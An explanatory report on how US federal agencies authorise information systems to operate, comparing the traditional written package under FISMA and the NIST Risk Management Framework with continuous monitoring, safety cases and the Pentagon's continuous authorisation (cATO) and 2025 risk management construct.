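# Documents or continuous monitoring: how governments authorise information systems and AI systems

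## What is being assured when a system is authorised?

An authorisation to operate (ATO) is a formal decision to accept the security risk of running a particular information system for a particular purpose. A United States federal agency needs one before it puts a system into service. A senior government officer, called the authorising official, makes the decision and is accountable for it. For decades these officials have relied on a written authorisation package, which an assessor checks once and the agency renews every few years. The United States and other governments are now moving towards evidence that agencies collect continuously from the running system.

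### The law and the official

The duty behind the decision comes from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Its central provision, *Federal agency responsibilities* in the U.S. Code, makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its information and systems, including systems that contractors run for it, in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. Senior officials must reduce risk "to an acceptable level". The agency must test the controls of every system in its inventory at least once a year and keep a process for fixing any problems found. Each year, an independent evaluator examines the agency's security programme using a sample of its systems.

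That provision requires acceptable risk, but it does not mention an authorisation to operate (ATO) or set out how anyone is to accept that risk. The procedure comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes federal security standards, and a circular from the White House budget office requires agencies to follow it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), usually shortened to RMF, sets out the process. Under it, the authorising official may delegate the analysis to a representative, but not the acceptance of risk. Outside firms may test the system but may not issue the ATO, as Carroll (2026) points out in *Outpaced*, a study of the process for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. When an authorising official leaves the post, the successor must review the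 documents and, if they find the risk acceptable, sign a new decision.

The signature covers a system in use. According to Carroll, the process evaluates people, procedures and technology together for one mission, so the same software needs a separate decision for another mission. Carroll calls it a common misconception that software with an ATO somewhere in government is approved everywhere. If one department already runs an authorised document-upload service, another can save work by reusing its package and issuing an "authorisation to use", without repeating all the tests. The second department's official still has to read the package and accept the risk to that department's data.

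### Seven steps, with a benefits agency as the example

Suppose a benefits agency wants to let people claim online. Claimants will file forms, upload payslips and change the bank account they are paid into, and staff will review the claims in the same system. Under the RMF, the agency follows seven steps. NIST lists them in order but lets agencies overlap or repeat steps once they have finished the first one.

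**Prepare.** The agency names the people who will fill each role, settles how much risk it will tolerate and decides how it will monitor controls later. It also draws the authorisation boundary, which marks what the decision will cover. Here the boundary includes the web application, the claims database and the staff procedure for changing a bank account, but not the parent department's shared login service. The claims service inherits protections from that login service, and a different official has accepted the risk of those protections. Carroll estimates that an application designed to run on one of the government's pre-secured platforms can inherit more than 80 per cent of its required controls. In the first review of the claims service, the team looks up the current status of inherited controls but does not retest them.

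**Categorise.** The team works out what harm would follow if the information leaked, somebody altered it or the service went down. A false bank account number would send a family's rent money to a thief. That harm is serious but far from a national disaster, so the team settles on a moderate impact level. This level determines the starting set of controls.

**Select.** A control is a single security requirement, such as multi-factor login. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists more than 1,000, and no system needs them all. The team starts with the standard set for a moderate system, drops controls that do not apply and adds others to address the system's own risks. It then writes the first version of the security plan and a strategy for monitoring the system. One line of the plan requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, for every staff account that can change a bank account number.

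**Implement.** Engineers put the controls in, and the team records in the plan how each one operates in this particular system.

**Assess.** An assessor, as independent as the authorising official requires, tests the controls against an assessment plan that the official has approved. In the example, the assessor finds that two staff accounts set up for overnight processing accept a password alone, and records this in the assessment report. If the team fixes the problem quickly, the assessor retests and adds the new result, but the original finding stays in the report. The team may also attach a reply disputing the finding. Weaknesses that still need fixing go into a third document, the plan of action and milestones.

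**Authorise.** The team sends the package to the official, who weighs the remaining risk against the need for the service. A refusal keeps the service offline or, if it is already running, stops it. The official may also approve the service with conditions. For example, the agency may run it for two years, provided that the two overnight accounts cannot access bank details until the team has fixed the accounts. The decision document sets out the terms, the expiry date and any events that would reopen the decision. The official can bring the expiry date forward at any time, and can withdraw the authorisation if the agency breaks the terms.

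**Monitor.** From then on, the agency watches for changes, retests controls at set intervals, updates the documents and regularly reports on the system's state to the official. At each review, the official decides whether the risk is still acceptable and renews or withdraws acceptance. NIST counts a change, such as a database upgrade, as significant when it is likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy. A significant change can send the team back to an earlier step.

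### What the package asserts

The three main documents make different kinds of assertion, and different people stand behind them.

In the **security plan**, the owner of the claims service asserts that the service has, or will have, certain controls. NIST allows the plan to describe controls "in place or planned", so a line about a second factor may describe a control that is only planned. By the end of the assessment, NIST expects the plan to accurately describe the controls that exist, and it expects the owner to revise the plan whenever the controls change.

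The **assessment report** is the assessor's statement that particular tests of particular controls gave particular results. It is the only one of the three whose author checked the system itself. Its findings hold for the day of the test. Whether they can be relied on six months later depends on what has happened to the system since and whether anyone has tested it again.

The **plan of action and milestones** is the owner's promise to deal with known weaknesses. It lists them with the work and resources that each needs and the dates for finishing. The plan need not include everything wrong with the system, because NIST requires no entry for a weakness that the authorising official accepts as it stands. A weakness left out for this reason appears only in the assessment report.

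An executive summary and privacy documents accompany these security documents, and the official can ask for more, such as a risk assessment or a contingency plan. But the framework does not require any of the three main documents to contain an argument that the claims service as a whole is safe enough to run.

### The safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The paper proposes this method for the most capable AI systems. Safety cases developed in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of the whole system.

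A safety case has claims, an argument and evidence. The top claim states an outcome, with a number if possible. In an illustration for an AI system, Buhl and colleagues treat the risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. Smaller claims support the top claim, and the argument explains why the top claim follows if they are true. Evidence, such as test results or a report from outside experts, supports the claims at the bottom. The author must also state which system the case covers, with which safeguards and for which users, and under what conditions the case lapses. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

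For the claims service, the top claim might be that thieves will divert fewer than one payment in 100,000. The argument could be that a thief can divert a payment only by changing the bank account number on file, that only the claimant or a member of staff can change that number, and that both routes have checks that stop nearly every attempt. The evidence would include simulated attacks and, later, the agency's fraud figures.

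Once the argument is written down, a reviewer can look for gaps in it. For example, a thief might ring the helpline and talk a clerk into making the change. The login control would not stop this, because the clerk is a member of staff with a genuine account and second factor. An assessor who worked through the agency's list of controls might mark every one as met without having to consider this attack.

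The two documents are closer in purpose than this suggests, since an authorising official also has to conclude that the overall risk is acceptable. In a package, the owner and the assessor record which listed controls the system meets, and the official judges from that record whether the risk is acceptable. In a safety case, the developer has to write down and defend the argument that it is. It is less clear whether this makes systems safer, since Buhl and colleagues themselves acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the method.

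### Documented, in place, working

A package and a safety case both describe a system, and the description can differ from the system. To find the differences, it helps to ask separately whether each safeguard is documented, whether it is in place and whether it works.

The security plan mentions a second factor for staff logins, so that safeguard is documented. It is not fully in place, because the assessor found two accounts without it. Even if the engineers fix both accounts, the safeguard would fail if a thief phoned the help desk, posed as a clerk and had the codes sent to a new phone.

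All of this is already part of the RMF. In NIST's short summary of the steps, the assessor determines whether controls are "in place, operating as intended, and producing the desired results". FedRAMP, the federal programme for assessing cloud services, uses "verification" for checking whether a documented measure is in place and "validation" for checking whether it has the intended effect.

Each answer needs a different kind of evidence. Anyone with the plan can see whether a measure is documented. Finding out whether it is in place means inspecting the system, and for something like login settings a script can check every account each night. Finding out whether it works is harder, because somebody has to try to get past it or study what happened when real attackers tried. NIST warns that automated tools may not produce information for every control, or for every part of one, and tells agencies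 to fill the gaps with manual assessments. A measure stays documented until somebody edits the plan, but an administrator can change an account in a minute, so a check that the measure is in place can go out of date much sooner.

The established process already includes continuous monitoring as well as documents. FISMA requires tests at least once a year. Monitoring is one of the RMF's steps, and under NIST's guidance an agency that lets its monitoring lapse may lose the authorisation. The 2018 framework also allows an official to drop the expiry date, under what it calls ongoing authorisation, once the system has passed a complete initial review and the agency has an adequate monitoring programme running. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a very large benefits agency, encourages its teams to move towards ongoing authorisation, and its *System Authorization* page describes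 the traditional ATO as "documentation-heavy and compliance-focused".

The dispute is over which evidence the official should rely on when deciding. With a fixed-term ATO, the official signs based on the package, and monitoring keeps the package up to date between signatures. Under ongoing authorisation, the official reviews current monitoring results at agreed intervals, or immediately if something serious happens. The system stays authorised only while the official finds the risk acceptable. The official is accountable for that risk in both cases.

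## Why did governments lose confidence in the written package?

The three-year renewal cycle comes from Circular A-130, the information management instructions issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The circular's security appendix, *Security of Federal Automated Information Systems*, dates from December 1985. In the version that applied until 2016, OMB told agencies to review a system's controls after any significant modification, "but at least every three years", and to match the scope and frequency of reviews to the risk. Three years was the longest gap allowed, but in practice it became the schedule, and agencies produced a large set of documents for each renewal.

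### From accreditation to ongoing authorisation

Agencies used to call the testing of controls "certification" and the official's signature "accreditation". *CA-06 Security Accreditation*, from the security design website Open Security Architecture, reproduces an old NIST control that applied the circular's three-year limit to the official's signature.

The Pentagon had its own procedures. In 1997 it adopted the DoD Information Technology Security Certification and Accreditation Process (DITSCAP), in which the programme manager, the users' representative, the certifier and the accrediting official recorded everything they had agreed about a system's security in one document. In 2007 it replaced DITSCAP with DIACAP, which had a standard list of controls and a scorecard of the ones a system met. In 2014 it replaced DIACAP with the RMF, which NIST had introduced for civilian agencies in 2010.

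In 2002, Congress passed the first FISMA, which required agencies to report on their security every year. In *Certification and Accreditation*, an undated note from the law's early years, OMB told agencies that it used these reports to track completion of the process, and that it considered a system in use "at-risk" unless they had fully certified and accredited it. An agency could therefore improve its figures by finishing packages, whether or not the work made its systems harder to attack.

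The State Department was already scanning and scoring its own computers under a programme called iPost when OMB's *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems* told all agencies in November 2013 to set up continuous monitoring by the end of the 2017 fiscal year. Agencies were to start by automating their hardware and software inventories, checks of configuration settings and searches for known vulnerabilities. Once an agency's monitoring was good enough, its officials could move from renewing authorisations every three years to ongoing authorisation. OMB added in a footnote that such monitoring met the circular's three-year requirement, so a separate reauthorisation was unnecessary.

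The circular still contained the old rule, however. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs called it one of the main obstacles to automated monitoring in *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014* (2014), its report on the bill to replace the first FISMA. The committee complained of "large binders of paperwork every three years" that improved security little for the effort involved. It also objected that the annual reports covered how far agencies had carried out their programmes but gave Congress only a limited view of whether the spending worked. Reported incidents at federal agencies had risen from 5,503 in 2006 to 48,562 in 2012. The committee acknowledged that better detection and reporting probably explained part of the rise, and the figures do not separate agencies with good packages from those with bad ones.

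Congress passed the new FISMA in December 2014. It listed "automated security tools to continuously diagnose and improve security" among the law's purposes, but it required agencies to test only once a year at a minimum, using automated tools. Nextgov's *From FITARA to FISMA Reform* (2014) overstated the law when it reported that agencies had to monitor their networks continuously and in real time. The law also gave OMB one year to remove "inefficient or wasteful reporting" from Circular A-130. OMB took about 19 months, publishing the new circular, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016), in July 2016. Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* reported that the new circular ended the requirement to authorise systems every three years.

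Carroll reports that, even after the rule changed, military agencies rarely achieve continuous monitoring, and that officials still grant authorisations of one to three years and review a system again when its authorisation expires. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced another reform.

### Packages go out of date

A security plan describes a system as it was when somebody wrote the plan. Engineers then install patches, add features and open new accounts. Katie Arrington, as the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, compared an ATO to "a snapshot in time" of software that changes with every version.

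An invented example shows how fast errors could build up. Suppose the package for the benefits agency's claims service contains 300 statements about its controls, all true on the day the official signs. Each month, 2 per cent of the statements that are still true become false. After one month, 294 are true. After 36 months, when the package comes up for renewal, about 145 are true (300 × 0.98³⁶) and more than half are false.

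Checking more often changes the result a great deal. The table assumes the team corrects every error it finds, by repairing the system or rewriting the statement.

| How often the agency checks the statements | Number still true at 36 months, just before the next check |
|---|---|
| Only at renewal | 145 |
| A different third of them each year | 188 |
| All of them every year | 235 |
| All of them every week | about 299 |

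A team that checks every week finds one or two newly false statements each time. The case in the second row could realistically occur under the law, because OMB told agencies that the annual FISMA test does not have to cover every control.

The 2 per cent is an assumption, and a real system would not change so evenly. The weekly figure also assumes that every statement can be checked. If a script can check only half of them, almost all of those 150 stay true, but only about 72 of the other 150 do if nobody checks them by hand. The count also gives every error equal weight, although one false statement about which accounts can change a claimant's bank details could matter more than 50 about staff training records.

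Packages also contain results copied from other packages. A team that builds on an authorised cloud service asks for access to the service's assessment and imports the results by hand. Carroll found that teams and officials rarely keep up with every later assessment of the services they use, and usually rely on someone else to tell them about new problems. As a result, the inherited statements in a package may be years old even when the team's own are current.

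### Slow and costly, by an unknown amount

Nobody can say how long an ATO takes on average. Carroll searched public sources and internal government repositories for baseline figures and found none, either for the whole process or for its stages. Estimates for the same system could differ widely because people start counting at different points. Programme managers count from the award of the contract, authorising officials from the day they receive a complete package, and contractors from the day they receive clear requirements.

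The closest thing to a measurement in Carroll's study is a cybersecurity firm's internal survey of 20 projects. The longest took 36 months, and more than half lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. Projects that took over a year were reportedly also delayed by expectations that were unclear or unavailable to the people working on them. One firm's 20 projects are not a representative sample of the government's systems, and the firm sells help with this process. The survey is better evidence of what causes delays than of how long the process typically takes.

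The causes of delay lie largely outside system testing. Teams told Carroll they had spent months finding an official with authority over their system and then learning which forms that official wanted. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorising officials, and they do not all use the same process or paperwork. Reports of an "ATO in a day" come from teams that had already invested in automation and knew their official. A company applying for the first time may spend much of its wait on steps that faster document review would not shorten.

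Cost figures are even harder to find, and Carroll does not say how much an authorisation costs. She does cite what agencies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which was that they wanted new cloud services but would not sponsor the authorisations because of the expense, including the extra staff or contractors they would need. In 2014 the Senate committee called the three-year paperwork poor value for money, also without giving a cost per system.

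Delay can make systems less safe, because security fixes may have to wait for approval too. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the company could not offer the government its more secure designs as quickly as it wanted, because each separate government cloud had to go through the process. She also quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. The account comes from a podcast, and Carroll cites no inquiry that confirmed it.

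### Who assesses, and who takes the blame

An assessor of a modern military system needs to understand the software, the likely attackers, the mission and the RMF. According to Carroll, few people know all four, and those who are best at breaking into systems are rarely specialists in the paperwork. She reports assessors asking for documents about physical hardware for systems that ran in a cloud, and others struggling with containers, which package software so that it runs the same on any machine. Methods also vary, from a physical audit of the system to a review of documents alone, and even authorisation by telephone.

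The authorising official must make a decision based on this work. Some of these officials are generals responsible for hundreds of systems, with a handful of staff. They cannot know each system well, so they tend to judge a team's care by whether its documents are complete and familiar. A package that "looks right", in Carroll's words, gets through more easily, regardless of how secure the system is. The Nimrod review, a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, made a similar complaint about safety cases in 2009.

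The most damaging complaint is that appearance has outweighed substance, because it means that the package could fail even on the day it was signed. It is also difficult to test. Carroll bases her account on interviews, official documents and earlier research, and does not compare the approved packages with the later security of the systems, which would be necessary to find out how often this has happened. Her explanation is plausible, though, because an official with no time to examine the system has little besides the package to judge it by, and a team that knows this will put its effort into the documents.

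Officials also have more reason to fear approving a bad system than delaying a good one. If a system they approved suffers a breach, their name is on the decision. If they ask for another document and a useful system arrives six months late, Carroll found no mechanism for holding them responsible for the delay. Programme managers face the opposite pressure because their superiors judge them on delivering on time and within budget. Some teams respond by looking for an official who asks for less documentation or accepts more risk.

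Congress tried to correct this imbalance for the military in its defence authorisation law for the 2026 fiscal year. The law sets deadlines for authorisation, requires officials to justify delays in writing, provides a route for appeals and requires regular reports to Congress. Carroll thinks it is too early to tell whether the Pentagon will enforce these rules firmly enough to change how officials behave. The rules do not cover the intelligence agencies, whose approval some military systems also need.

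### The personnel office and its expired authorisations

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps the federal government's staff records and, in 2015, ran most of its background investigations. In November 2014 its Inspector General reported that 11 of the agency's major systems were running without a valid authorisation, and recommended that it consider shutting such systems down. OPM kept them running, and the following summer it disclosed that attackers had stolen the background investigation records of about 21.5 million people.

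Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The Inspector General saw from the lapsed authorisations that managers were not keeping up with their security reviews, and he warned the agency before the public knew of any theft. To that extent the paper process worked, and the agency's leaders did not act on the warning. But the attackers got in with a contractor's stolen login, not through the lapsed paperwork itself. The same audit had found that none of OPM's major applications required staff to log in with a government smart card, which makes a stolen password much less useful.

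Eleven fresh packages would not necessarily have changed this, because an official could have signed each one with the missing smart-card login listed as a weakness to fix later. The audit was published before the agency discovered the theft, so it could not show that the attackers came in through a system with a lapsed authorisation. The case is good evidence that officials may leave known problems unfixed, and monitoring would have had the same problem if nobody had acted on its results.

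### What Microsoft told the Pentagon

In the case of Microsoft's engineers, the document was current but incomplete. The Pentagon requires people who handle its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft used engineers in other countries, including China, to help maintain the department's cloud systems. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the company got round the rule with "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. It found that the escorts often lacked the technical skill to do this effectively.

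In August 2025 ProPublica obtained the security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the Pentagon that year. Microsoft did not mention operations in China or foreign engineers in the plan. The company maintains that it had disclosed the escort programme, but top Pentagon officials said they had not known about it. Both statements could be true if Microsoft told lower-ranking officials or disclosed the programme outside the plan.

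The Pentagon sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and began investigating whether any of the engineers had compromised national security. In September it banned its technology suppliers from using China-based staff, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The omission is not evidence that an engineer stole or damaged anything.

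The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Microsoft Omitted Key Details in DOD Security Filings on China-Related Program* (2025) that the Pentagon cannot reduce risks it does not know about. This is a serious objection to relying on a plan that the supplier writes. An authorising official who read every page of Microsoft's plan would have accepted the risk without knowing who helped to maintain the system.

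More frequent checks might not have helped, because the plan was from the same year and its age was not the problem. A script that checked whether every account belonged to a cleared American could have passed the escorts' accounts without showing who was directing the work. To find that out, somebody would have had to look at staffing records or ask the people doing the job.

The written plan was still useful in the dispute that followed, because reporters could compare Microsoft's claim that it had disclosed the arrangement with what the company had written. They could not do this for another Microsoft government cloud, where ProPublica learned of a similar arrangement. Microsoft said it had described that arrangement in its FedRAMP documents but declined to release them, citing security.

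### The case for documents

Monitoring still requires a written statement of how the system is supposed to be set up. Suppose a script reports that two accounts in the claims service accept a password alone. The agency may have forgotten them, or the official may have approved an exception because the accounts can reach only a test database. The settings are identical in both cases, so nobody can distinguish a fault from an exception using the script's report unless somebody has recorded the decision.

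For this reason OMB kept the security plan when it called for continuous monitoring. Agencies still had to account in the plan for every control in the standard starting set and record why they had dropped any. OMB also warned that data from the first four automated tasks would not be enough for an official to judge whether all of a system's controls worked. It required agencies to write a monitoring strategy, and to authorise every system in the ordinary way before monitoring it under the new programme. The Senate committee, which had complained about binders, also accepted that "some level of documentation is necessary".

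A description of the design also lets a reviewer find mistakes in the plan itself, which checking the system against the plan would miss. In the claims service, a monitoring tool could correctly report that the helpline follows its written procedure, but someone who reads the procedure can spot the risk from a fraudulent caller before the service opens.

Agencies also need a record of who accepted which risk. After a major incident, Congress requires the agency to report its earlier risk assessments of the affected systems and how far those systems complied with security requirements at the time. A dashboard that shows only current settings can't provide this history, so the agency needs dated records, including the name of the official who decided that a known weakness could wait. Without them, managers could claim after a breach that nobody had told them of the problem, or that somebody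 else had agreed to it.

Written assessments can also save other agencies work. FedRAMP publishes the results of one standard assessment of a cloud service in a shared repository, so hundreds of agencies can use them without repeating the tests. OMB described reusing assessment results as critical to a security programme affordable for the government.

Carroll describes how reusing packages often fails in the military. Officials want different controls and formats, teams cannot search one another's repositories, and the official who holds a package has to approve access by hand, so many teams give up and start again. But these are faults in how agencies write and store their documents. Carroll proposes putting packages into a common format that software can read, which would make them easier to reuse and update.

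Requiring approval before a system starts also gives security officials some power. In an invented case used throughout Carroll's study, an official insists on every control at the outset because he fears the team will do no more security work once the system is authorised. The demand can be unreasonable, but the fear is sensible when managers are under pressure to add features. The Defense Innovation Board, which advised the Pentagon, proposed removing the requirements that must be met before authorisation and making suppliers pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military systems because a fine cannot recover stolen secrets.

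These arguments apply most strongly to records of an agency's intentions and decisions. In a traditional package, those records expire on the same date as statements about current settings, even though the settings need checking far more often.

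## How does continuous authorisation work in practice?

Under continuous authorisation (cATO), an official approves the way a team changes its system. The approval covers the pipeline that builds and tests the software, the platform it runs on, the people who operate both, and the monitoring after release. An update that passes the agreed checks goes live without a new approval. A team that releases software twice a week makes about 300 updates in three years, too many for an official to review one by one.

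Continuous authorisation depends on DevSecOps, in which one team develops, secures and runs software and releases it in small batches. The US Department of Defense (DoD) calls units that work this way software factories. To get a cATO, a factory must meet the standards in DoD's 2024 *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria*.

### One patch, from code to dashboard

Suppose the benefits agency ran its claims service under DoD's criteria, and researchers announced a flaw in an open-source library that the service uses to open uploaded payslips. Attackers could use the flaw to take over a server. The limits in this example are invented, but the kinds of check come from DoD's list.

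The team first searches its software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the components in each release, to find out whether it is affected. DoD requires teams to keep an archive of these lists and to explain how they check them against newly published vulnerabilities. The library is on the list, so an engineer replaces it with the repaired version and commits the change (saves it to the team's shared code). A colleague reviews the change.

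The commit starts the pipeline, which builds a new copy of the service and scans it in several ways. One scan compares the components with databases of known vulnerabilities. Another checks the code for dangerous patterns without running it, and a third attacks a running copy in a test environment, for example by uploading malformed payslips. The results go to a control gate, which stops any release that breaks the limits agreed between the official and the team. Here, no release may contain a critical or high-severity weakness, but a moderate one may go through if the team fixes it within 30 days. The scans find one moderate weakness, so the gate lets the release through and the team adds the weakness to its plan of action and milestones.

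The pipeline then installs the new version, setting up the servers from stored configuration files so that the live system matches the tested one. Monitoring tools check the running service and can automatically shut down a container that behaves abnormally. The dashboard shows the new version, the scan results and the open weakness. The official can look at all this the same afternoon but does not need to sign anything.

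The official made the important decision much earlier, by agreeing the limits, so the protection depends on how good the tests behind the gate are. Suppose the same patch accidentally let staff change a claimant's bank account without the second factor. All three scans could miss this, because the components have no known flaws and the code contains no obviously dangerous pattern. To catch it, the team would need a test that tries to change an account without the second factor and blocks the release if the attempt succeeds. DoD asks teams to describe every gate and demonstrate it in action, but it also accepts screenshots of a gate's output, which are weaker evidence that the gate would stop a bad release.

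### When a person has to decide again

If a gate closes, the release stops and the team has to deal with the finding. The cATO itself is not in question.

An alert from the live service goes to the cybersecurity service provider, an organisation that monitors and defends military systems. The provider investigates with the security assessor, and either can start a review of the cATO if the problem falls outside the agreed limits. DoD's chief information security officer then decides whether to revoke the cATO.

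DoD's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), the memorandum that set the department's policy, lists grounds for revoking a cATO, including poor security found by monitoring or outside assessors, an incident caused by bad practice, and a change in how much risk the department will tolerate. A team could therefore lose its cATO even if its system had not changed.

Revoking continuous authorisation need not take the service offline, because the system can return to its original ATO if the previous authorising official approves. This makes revocation easier to use as a penalty, since nobody has to shut down a system soldiers depend on. But the fallback is safe only if the original package still describes the system, and DoD requires teams to update those documents as monitoring results come in.

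The permission also covers only what is inside the authorisation boundary. If the claims team wanted to check account names against a bank's records, it would need a new outside connection. The code for that connection might pass every gate, but somebody would still have to decide whether the agency should accept the risk of linking the two systems.

### Kessel Run

The practice began at Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. According to Rise8's *History*, Air Force official Lauren Knausenberger approved the first cATO on 18 April 2018, in a memorandum on "ongoing authorization for agile software development". The first two applications, Raven and Marauder, ran on the military's network for secret information. Kessel Run borrowed some of its methods from two other government teams, including one at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency that already advertised an "ATO in a day".

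Rise8 says that Kessel Run could produce a complete, current authorisation package for every release. By this account, the team still documented and tested its controls, but automatically and much more often. Rise8 has an interest in the story because its founder, Bryon Kroger, had led the Kessel Run team and coined the term cATO.

Rise8 complains that other units then adopted the term without doing the work it required. It says senior leaders began to talk of certifying "the people and the process" instead of the systems, and some teams won permission to release software continuously through political favour. In 2022 DoD's chief software officer, Jason Weiss, made a similar point about the term, telling reporters that different services had used it in different ways and caused confusion, according to Federal News Network. He did not endorse the charge of favouritism.

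The complaint matters because a skilled team with a good pipeline can still release an insecure system. The 2024 criteria partly address this. Assessors examine the platform, the processes and the people, but the team must also provide test results and let outsiders attack the system.

### What a team must show first

NIST sets the general rules. Under its 2011 guide to continuous monitoring, SP 800-137, agencies should decide how often to check each control, based on factors such as how often the control changes and how much depends on it. "Continuous" therefore means often enough to support decisions about risk. An agency might check a login setting every few minutes and a training record once a year. Neither this guide nor NIST's RMF (SP 800-37) requires a DevSecOps pipeline, even for ongoing authorisation.

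In a 2022 memorandum, the US Department of Defense admitted that its use of the Risk Management Framework concentrated on obtaining authorisations and fell short on monitoring systems afterwards. The memorandum set three conditions for a continuous authorisation to operate (cATO).

The first is continuous monitoring, with every control feeding into a dashboard that the authorising official can see. Manual checks may run less often but must be part of the plan. The second is active cyber defence, meaning defenders can respond to an attack in real time or close to it. DoD states that scanning and patching alone are not enough. The third is a secure software supply chain, which requires the team to build its software on an approved DevSecOps design.

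The 2024 criteria list the evidence required for these conditions. A factory must already hold a valid ATO with no findings rated "High" or "Very High". A qualified outside firm must test both its development and live environments by attacking them within 90 days, and again every year. The team must show who does which job, prove that each person has the right training, and rehearse its response to security alerts and closed gates.

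To apply for a cATO, a team must also submit almost the whole traditional package of documents, including the security plan, the assessment plan, a risk assessment, the plan of action and milestones, the signed ATO and plans for incidents and disasters. DoD nevertheless describes the cATO as a move away from a "document-based approach".

In the 2022 memorandum, DoD wanted all controls on the dashboard, but in the 2024 criteria it asked teams only to show which controls were on it. The later wording is more realistic, since no sensor can detect whether a manager reviewed a procedure properly. It also means that two systems with a cATO may give their officials very different views of what is happening.

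Approval takes more signatures than an ordinary ATO. The authorising official and the chief information security officer of the service or agency take the request to their counterpart for the whole department, who decides. The cATO then has no expiry date and lasts as long as the system continues to meet the required standard. The original ATO stays in force, and the cATO changes only the rules for renewing it.

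### The 2025 construct

In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC), which extends this approach from software factories to military systems in general. DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a one-page chart, matches each of the construct's five phases to steps of the RMF.

| CSRMC phase | RMF steps | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorise, select | The team forms, defines the need and chooses the security requirements |
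| Build | Implement | Engineers put the requirements in place, up to a first usable version |
| Test | Assess | Testers look for weaknesses before full operation, with simulated attacks on high-risk systems |
| Onboard | Authorise | The cybersecurity service provider reviews the risk and connects the system to monitoring |
| Operations | Monitor | Staff follow dashboards and alerts, and can disconnect a system that becomes too dangerous |

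The table still includes all seven RMF steps, which suggests a smaller change than MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, described when it reported that the construct replaces the RMF. The bigger change is the service provider's role. During onboarding, the provider checks the most important controls and can admit a system fully or keep it isolated for further review. During operations, the provider's watch officer decides whether to disconnect a high-risk system. The chart does not mention the authorising official, so it is unclear whose decision would stand if the official wanted to keep a system running and the watch officer wanted to disconnect it.

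Ten principles, which the Pentagon calls tenets, accompany the phases:

- automation
- critical controls
- continuous monitoring, control and ATO
- DevSecOps
- cyber survivability, or the ability to keep working through an attack
- training
- enterprise services and inheritance, which let systems share protections
- operationalisation
- reciprocity, or accepting one another's assessments
- cybersecurity assessments based on real threats

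Some of the tenets in DoD's *Strategic Tenets* overlap. For example, "operationalization" includes proactive monitoring, which is hard to tell apart from the tenet on continuous monitoring. Each description is one sentence long and sets no limits or test methods, so an official could not use it to decide whether a particular system is safe enough. The 2024 criteria are much more useful for this.

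### What was in place by late 2026

The Pentagon had issued some of the supporting rules by then but had not completed the overhaul. In 2026 its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, told a conference that the department was "already moving out on overhauling" the RMF and the ATO process (GovCIO Media, *Pentagon CIO Says RMF, ATO Reforms Underway*). In July the department still listed both the RMF instruction and the 2022 cATO memorandum in its online policy library, which suggests that it had not formally withdrawn either.

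Later that month Davies set minimum standards for the service providers on which the construct relies. Edwards (2026), in *DOW CIO Issues Memo on Cybersecurity Service Provider Certification Requirements*, reports that providers must triage an incident within 72 hours and report it to U.S. Cyber Command within 24 hours. The 72-hour limit is long compared with the "real-time" defence that the Pentagon promises, although a provider may act much sooner.

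A new Pentagon software instruction took effect on 8 September. It calls for a "comprehensive software evidence package" and sets rules on AI-written code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The services have also been adding their own rules. For example, the U.S. Army's *Army Transition to Continuous Authority to Operate* (2024) sets criteria for moving from an ATO to a cATO.

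None of these documents reports how many systems have passed through the five phases or how long they took. In August 2026, Carroll judged the construct too recent to assess.

Congress has meanwhile addressed delays through section 1521 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025 and introduced the deadlines, written justifications and appeals described earlier. Carroll calls the deadlines department-wide, but the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes them as applying only to authorisations for "cloud-hosted platforms, services, and applications". Software that runs on a drone or inside a ship's radar may not qualify.

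Much also depends on the length of the deadlines, because a generous limit would change little. The House of Representatives' version of the bill did not specify a number of days and left the Pentagon's chief information officer to choose one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed, Ease of Technological*. The final law also requires the department to report to Congress twice a year on approvals, refusals and the qualifications of the staff involved. These reports could provide some of the figures that Carroll could not find.

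### Medicare and the British military

CMS, which runs the Medicare health insurance programme, bases continuous authorisation on the condition of each running system rather than on approval of a pipeline. Teams in the continuous authorisation programme must still review every change to make sure the system remains eligible.

CMS's *Ongoing Authorization (OA)* sets strict entry requirements. A system needs an ATO with at least six months left and a security assessment from the past year. High-impact and high-value systems also need a recent penetration test. Every system must run entirely in Amazon's cloud and already send data on its hardware, software, settings and vulnerabilities to the agency's monitoring tools. The authorising official then signs an agreement with the system's business owner, and the system no longer needs the three-yearly renewal that applies to other CMS systems.

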